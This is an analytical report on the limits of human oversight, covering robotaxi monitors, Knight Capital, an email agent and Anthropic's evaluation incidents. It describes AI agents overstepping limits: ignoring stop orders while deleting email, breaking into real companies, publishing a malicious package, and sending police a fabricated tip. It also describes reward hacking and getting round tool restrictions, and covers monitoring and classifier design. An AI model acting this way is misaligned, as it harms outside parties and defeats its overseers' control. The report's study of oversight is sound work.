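Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By March 2026, it had reported 17 crashes to NHTSA, all with a monitor present, according to Electrek. Tesla at first withheld the crash descriptions as confidential business information but released them in May.

Most of the 17 crashes were minor. EVwire reproduces the reports and gives an average speed of 5.9 mph. In one crash, another car ran into the back of a robotaxi waiting to turn left. No monitor could have prevented that, so not all 17 were failures of oversight.

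Tesla's robotaxis had their first 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis crashed about four times as often, even with a second safeguard in the car. The comparison is rough because 14 crashes is a small number and the federal reports may include slight contacts that Tesla's figure leaves out.

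Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. According to Motorhead, its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and had 24 crashes, or about one every 80,000 miles. On these figures, cars without monitors crashed less often per mile than cars with them. The monitors may still have prevented crashes, since the software had changed and Tesla presumably removed monitors where it expected the cars to do well. But the crash figures show no sign that the monitors made a large difference.

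In five crashes, a remote employee was driving. Electrek (2026) describes the first, in July 2025. The software was not moving the car forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph after a monitor had asked for help with navigation. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel both times.

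At 8 mph, a car covers about 3.6 metres a second. If it became obvious five metres from the fence that the remote driver wasn't going to stop, the monitor had about 1.4 seconds to act. The monitor had also just handed the problem to the remote driver and may have assumed that the driver could see the kerb. The remote driver had joined in the middle of an unusual situation and was relying on cameras. The driver's problem was probably a lack of information, which fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over without an up-to-date picture.

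In the third crash, in Houston, a car had stopped on a dead-end street. A remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

### Remote staff who answer questions

Waymo and Zoox, two of Tesla's competitors, use remote staff differently. Motorhead reviewed more than 2,700 of their reports and found no crash in which a remote employee was driving. The industry's standard for automated driving distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the software while the car continues to drive itself.

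Remote assistants don't watch a car continuously. When the car requests help, for example with passing a blocked lane, an assistant looks at the scene and responds. If the car doesn't detect a hazard, it won't send a request, and a person might not look at the scene until after a crash. Remote assistance therefore leaves almost no time to intervene in an emergency that develops within seconds.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stalled, according to Walford. Waymo later said that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had caused a backlog. This arrangement resembles a permission prompt more than live monitoring, and there may be too few people to answer. A car that waits for an answer is less likely to hit anyone than one that guesses, but hundreds of waiting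 cars can block the streets for other traffic, including emergency vehicles.

Walford describes a Hunter College analysis that challenges Waymo's safety claims. It puts the cars' rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, but it compares cars in several cities with drivers in one. The figure mostly measures the software, because no person was there to correct it.

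### An agent that kept deleting email

A person supervising a software agent can also have little time to intervene. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, in this case a Mac mini.

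The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction in the process. Willison also describes the screenshots, in which one of the agent's commands had a note about moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep.

Yue noticed quickly. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that". She told the agent to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

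Yue stopped the agent by shutting down the programs running on the computer itself, a detail that press accounts tend to leave out. In a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent then admitted that it had broken her instruction and promised not to do it again, but the promise was no protection because the agent had already lost one instruction.

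Yue had the competence and authority to act, and she objected within about a minute of asking what was happening, but she had no stop mechanism within reach. Her chat messages went to the agent itself, which may not have processed them before issuing its next command. She needed a stop control outside the agent's reasoning, as Bengio and colleagues recommend.

The approval step failed for a similar reason. Yue had asked the agent to get approval for each decision, but only through an instruction it had to remember. Yan cites the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. If the email software had required a click from Yue for every deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted emails without approval, even after forgetting the instruction.

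Yue had several minutes to stop the deletions, but the agent deleted more messages each minute. There may have been much more time to recover them, since the agent's note mentioned the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but it is unclear from the posts how much Yue lost permanently.

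Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. That inbox was apparently too small to make the agent condense the conversation, so the testing couldn't have revealed this fault.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even software without AI can act faster than the people in charge of it can respond. On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

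The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which began sending orders to the market without detecting that other traders had already filled them.

In the hour and a half before the market opened and the losses began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, employees knew something was badly wrong but couldn't find the source. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

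Knight's staff therefore had about 90 minutes to prevent the whole loss and another 45 to limit it, far longer than the seconds available in Tempe. They had the power to shut the system down, but they lacked the information to find the fault and had no procedure for deciding when to stop everything and investigate later.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule, which already applied in 2012, requires brokers to have automatic controls, so that stopping bad orders doesn't depend on someone finding such a fault in time. The controls must reject orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

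These checks work like a coding agent's deny rules and apply to every order. They suit a market where the danger is easy to express as a number. Similar limits for an email agent would be harder to write because they would have to define which messages matter.

### The interventions that nobody reports

Like most incident reports, these accounts seldom include successes. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but when a safety monitor brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Suppose Tesla's first 14 robotaxi crashes had all been preventable. The federal record would contain the same 14 crashes whether the monitors had prevented crashes in 86 of 100 dangerous situations (a catch rate of 86%) or in one of 15 (about 7%).

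Incident reports can miss successful interventions. Before the Tempe crash, the operator of an Uber test car took control to avoid an oncoming car that had entered the test car's lane. The operator avoided that car but hit a parked one, so the event appears in a list of crashes. Without that collision, the intervention might never have reached the NTSB's report. Software users have even less reason to report a success, since there is little to tell when they stop an agent after its first wrong deletion.

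Companies could supply some of the missing figures. Whenever an Uber operator took over, the tablet displayed two buttons, one for a potentially dangerous situation and one for a harmless oddity. Publishing the number of takeovers marked potentially dangerous, alongside the crashes, would give a rough idea of how many dangers operators had caught. Some of those takeovers would have been unnecessary, because the car might have braked by itself a moment later. After Tempe, Uber showed that it could replay a recorded crash in simulation with different software. A company could also replay each takeover without the human's intervention and count how many end in a collision.

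## Incident reports from AI laboratories that reviewed transcripts afterwards

An AI agent can break into a stranger's database without anyone noticing for months. Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of its test runs, which record what the model did and the reasoning it wrote out. In 2026, the company reviewed past runs and found cases in which its models had acted on real systems outside the tests.

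| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | What prompted the search |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system | January 2026 | August | Gathering transcripts for an independent investigator |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs | Between April and July | 24 July | A disclosure by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Between April and July | 24 July | The same disclosure |
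| An unreleased research model broke into a company's application | Between April and July | 24 July | The same disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | An internal review |

### Four exercises that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability to choose suitable safeguards. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises that went wrong, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth.

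An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company knew. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its practice target, a fictional company, without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name. The model recognised that this company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

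Mythos 5 read that its fictional target would install a software package whose name nobody had registered yet. It uploaded a malicious package under that name to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

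The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own practice target unreachable, so it could no longer finish the exercise. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected passwords, changed the settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

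Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its released products because they would have interfered with the tests. The models kept their ordinary safety training but were told to attack something. The incidents therefore can't show how often Claude does such things in everyday use. Even among hacking tests, the rate varies widely. Three of the incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, whereas the UK AI Security Institute, which had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, saw the model exceed the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

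### Hours in which nobody intervened

The supervisors of test cars and robotaxis sometimes had only a second or two to react. A person monitoring these runs would have had much longer, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package at about action 67 of 1,881 and published it at about action 1,400. If its actions were evenly spread, 7 to 24 hours passed in between. Someone who looked at the transcript every few hours could have stopped it. They wouldn't have needed much expertise to be suspicious, since the model spent much of that time trying to register email accounts and looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

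There was less time to intervene with Opus 4.7. About 95 actions passed between its discovery of the real company and the deletion of the user's account, or roughly 30 to 90 minutes on the same assumption. But three other runs attacked the same company, and the model found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other copies of the model had created. Unless the runs were almost simultaneous, reviewing the earliest one quickly could have protected the company from the rest.

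An overseer would have had even less to do in the January run. When Opus 4.6 saw that it couldn't reach its target, it tried to abort the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. A person who received any of those requests could have ended the run. Instead, the run continued until the model had used up its allowance of text.

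### Three incidents in a day

Anthropic's staff could have stopped these tests at any time, but they did not know anything was wrong. They found out only because another company had trouble.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all of them that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The first two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

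The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months before someone looked for it and found it in a day.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had looked at the transcripts earlier. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had put more effort into monitoring the agents its employees use, and that monitoring had left out evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments.

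Sampling catches common problems well but often misses rare ones. Three of the four incidents consisted of a single run. If the reviews covered a random tenth of all runs, they would have had a 90% chance of missing each of those three. They would also have missed all four of Opus 4.7's runs about two times in three. Even when a sample includes the right transcript, the automated reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

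### The missing batch and the wider scan

The July review was incomplete because Anthropic, to work quickly, had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They scanned the transcripts and found the January incident.

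Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

At this scale, people can read only a small fraction of the transcripts. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, and the transcripts of the four incidents each covered at least ten hours of activity. People can decide what the scan should look for and examine the cases Claude reports, but they depend on Claude to read the transcripts and choose which to report. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it later analysed the models' behaviour. Its researchers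 designed the automated graders and read outputs the graders had flagged, but they couldn't check every grade by hand.

The scan's result is reassuring only if Claude rarely misses such cases. Claude found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence of that, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate better by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts.

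### Correct flags that people dismissed

A person may dismiss a real problem even after software flags it. Anthropic found this in its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. If a task has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat instead of doing the work.

Automated monitors flagged suspect training environments, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

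Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could remove or fix them. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

With faults that common, the reviewers' mistakes more likely came from too much work than from the rarity of real problems. Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags the reviewers dismissed, so nobody can calculate their catch rate, but the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

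These flags concerned training, and nothing suggests that anyone saw and dismissed a warning about the four exercises. But Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents, because a model that earns rewards by cheating may become more willing to break rules elsewhere.

### Running the monitors again

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught the three it had found in July.

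New monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment caught the behaviour reliably. The company had built them in response to the incidents, so they were likely to do well on the same transcripts.

The filters that stop people from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have ended all three sessions almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. The filters would have ended every other hacking exercise too. When Anthropic applied them to the models' actions alone, the filters flagged over 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Using the filters in such tests would protect outsiders but make the tests impossible, so Anthropic doesn't use them there.

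Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. Anthropic judges that auto mode would have prevented harm in two of the three incidents. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Repeated blocks would also have restored the permission prompts, but there may be nobody to answer them in an unattended test.

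One type of monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would have flagged two of the incidents and missed the other.

Three incidents are too few to estimate a catch rate for any of these monitors. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the new blocking monitors would interrupt harmless tests.

### Blocking first and alerting a person

The most important change is that Anthropic now uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to block certain actions before they happen during its hacking tests. If the model being tested aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

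Unlike the operator in Tempe, a person who gets an alert from this classifier doesn't have to react quickly, because the software has already stopped the run. They can take an hour to work out what the model was doing. The arrangement fails if the classifier doesn't detect the danger, because the person then gets no alert.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new rules. Test environments must normally have no internet access, and the testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also run a live monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes beyond its scope.

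Two of the rules are closely tied to what went wrong. Testers should confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way, as happened in three of the four incidents. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

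Written limits can lose their effect within a few turns, so technical barriers remain necessary. When Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and added a reminder that other systems were off limits, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

These changes were not yet in place during a test on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page, from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for the public to send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and the model filled it in.

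Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." The model added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

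A person asked to approve this action would have had a good chance of stopping it, because anyone could recognise the danger without technical knowledge and the invented sighting was visible in the form. But the test was automated, so nobody saw the message before it went out.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip during an internal review on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

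*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the recipients of the false tip found it in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded for investigation. If the tip had reached a detective, somebody might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The discovery came nearly three weeks after Anthropic published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. It is consistent with those results, since the company had said only that it found no other incidents as serious as the four break-ins. A search for break-ins gives little assurance about other kinds of harm, because a single false form looks very different from an attack on a database.

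Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the tip with other behaviour that the company considers much less severe than the hacking incidents. The company's models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

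Anthropic shut down the automated process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The tip predates the new blocking classifier, so it doesn't show that the classifier failed. But cutting off internet access suggests that Anthropic wasn't yet willing to rely on monitoring alone.

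### Correcting the first account

Anthropic published its first report in July, a week after it began its review. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it considered this too generous, because the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. The company said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

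In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

The July report had also described it as encouraging that the research model stopped by itself. When researchers replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5% of the time, so relying on it to recognise its own mistake would usually have failed.

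Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which decides what to search for and what to publish. The company has an interest in presenting the incidents as manageable, though it also disclosed facts that reflect badly on it. METR's investigation is meant to be an independent check. Under an initial eight-week agreement, which the two can extend, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers have also received employee-level access to internal systems. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

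### What late review could repair

The reviews gave the affected organisations information they didn't have. A company can change leaked login details and close the gap an intruder used once it knows about them. Anthropic began working with two of the organisations on repairs in July and had notified all the affected parties by September. It also corrected the misconfiguration before it could affect further tests.

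Late review works best when developers have saved an earlier version of the system. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. It discarded three days of training, restored a version of the model saved before the problem began, and changed the environments responsible. Anthropic lost time and computing power but could reverse almost all of the damage.

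Some of the harm to outside organisations cannot be undone. A backup might restore the user account that Opus 4.7 deleted, but nobody can restore the privacy of copied messages or of personal information that has been read. In Mythos 5's case, PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, which limited the number of victims far more than a review weeks later could have. By then, however, the model had already used one company's leaked login details.

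Unless the organisation discovered the January break-in itself, the delay left it unaware for more than six months that it should change its passwords and reverse the settings that Opus 4.6 had weakened. Anyone else who found the machine during that time could have got in the same way.
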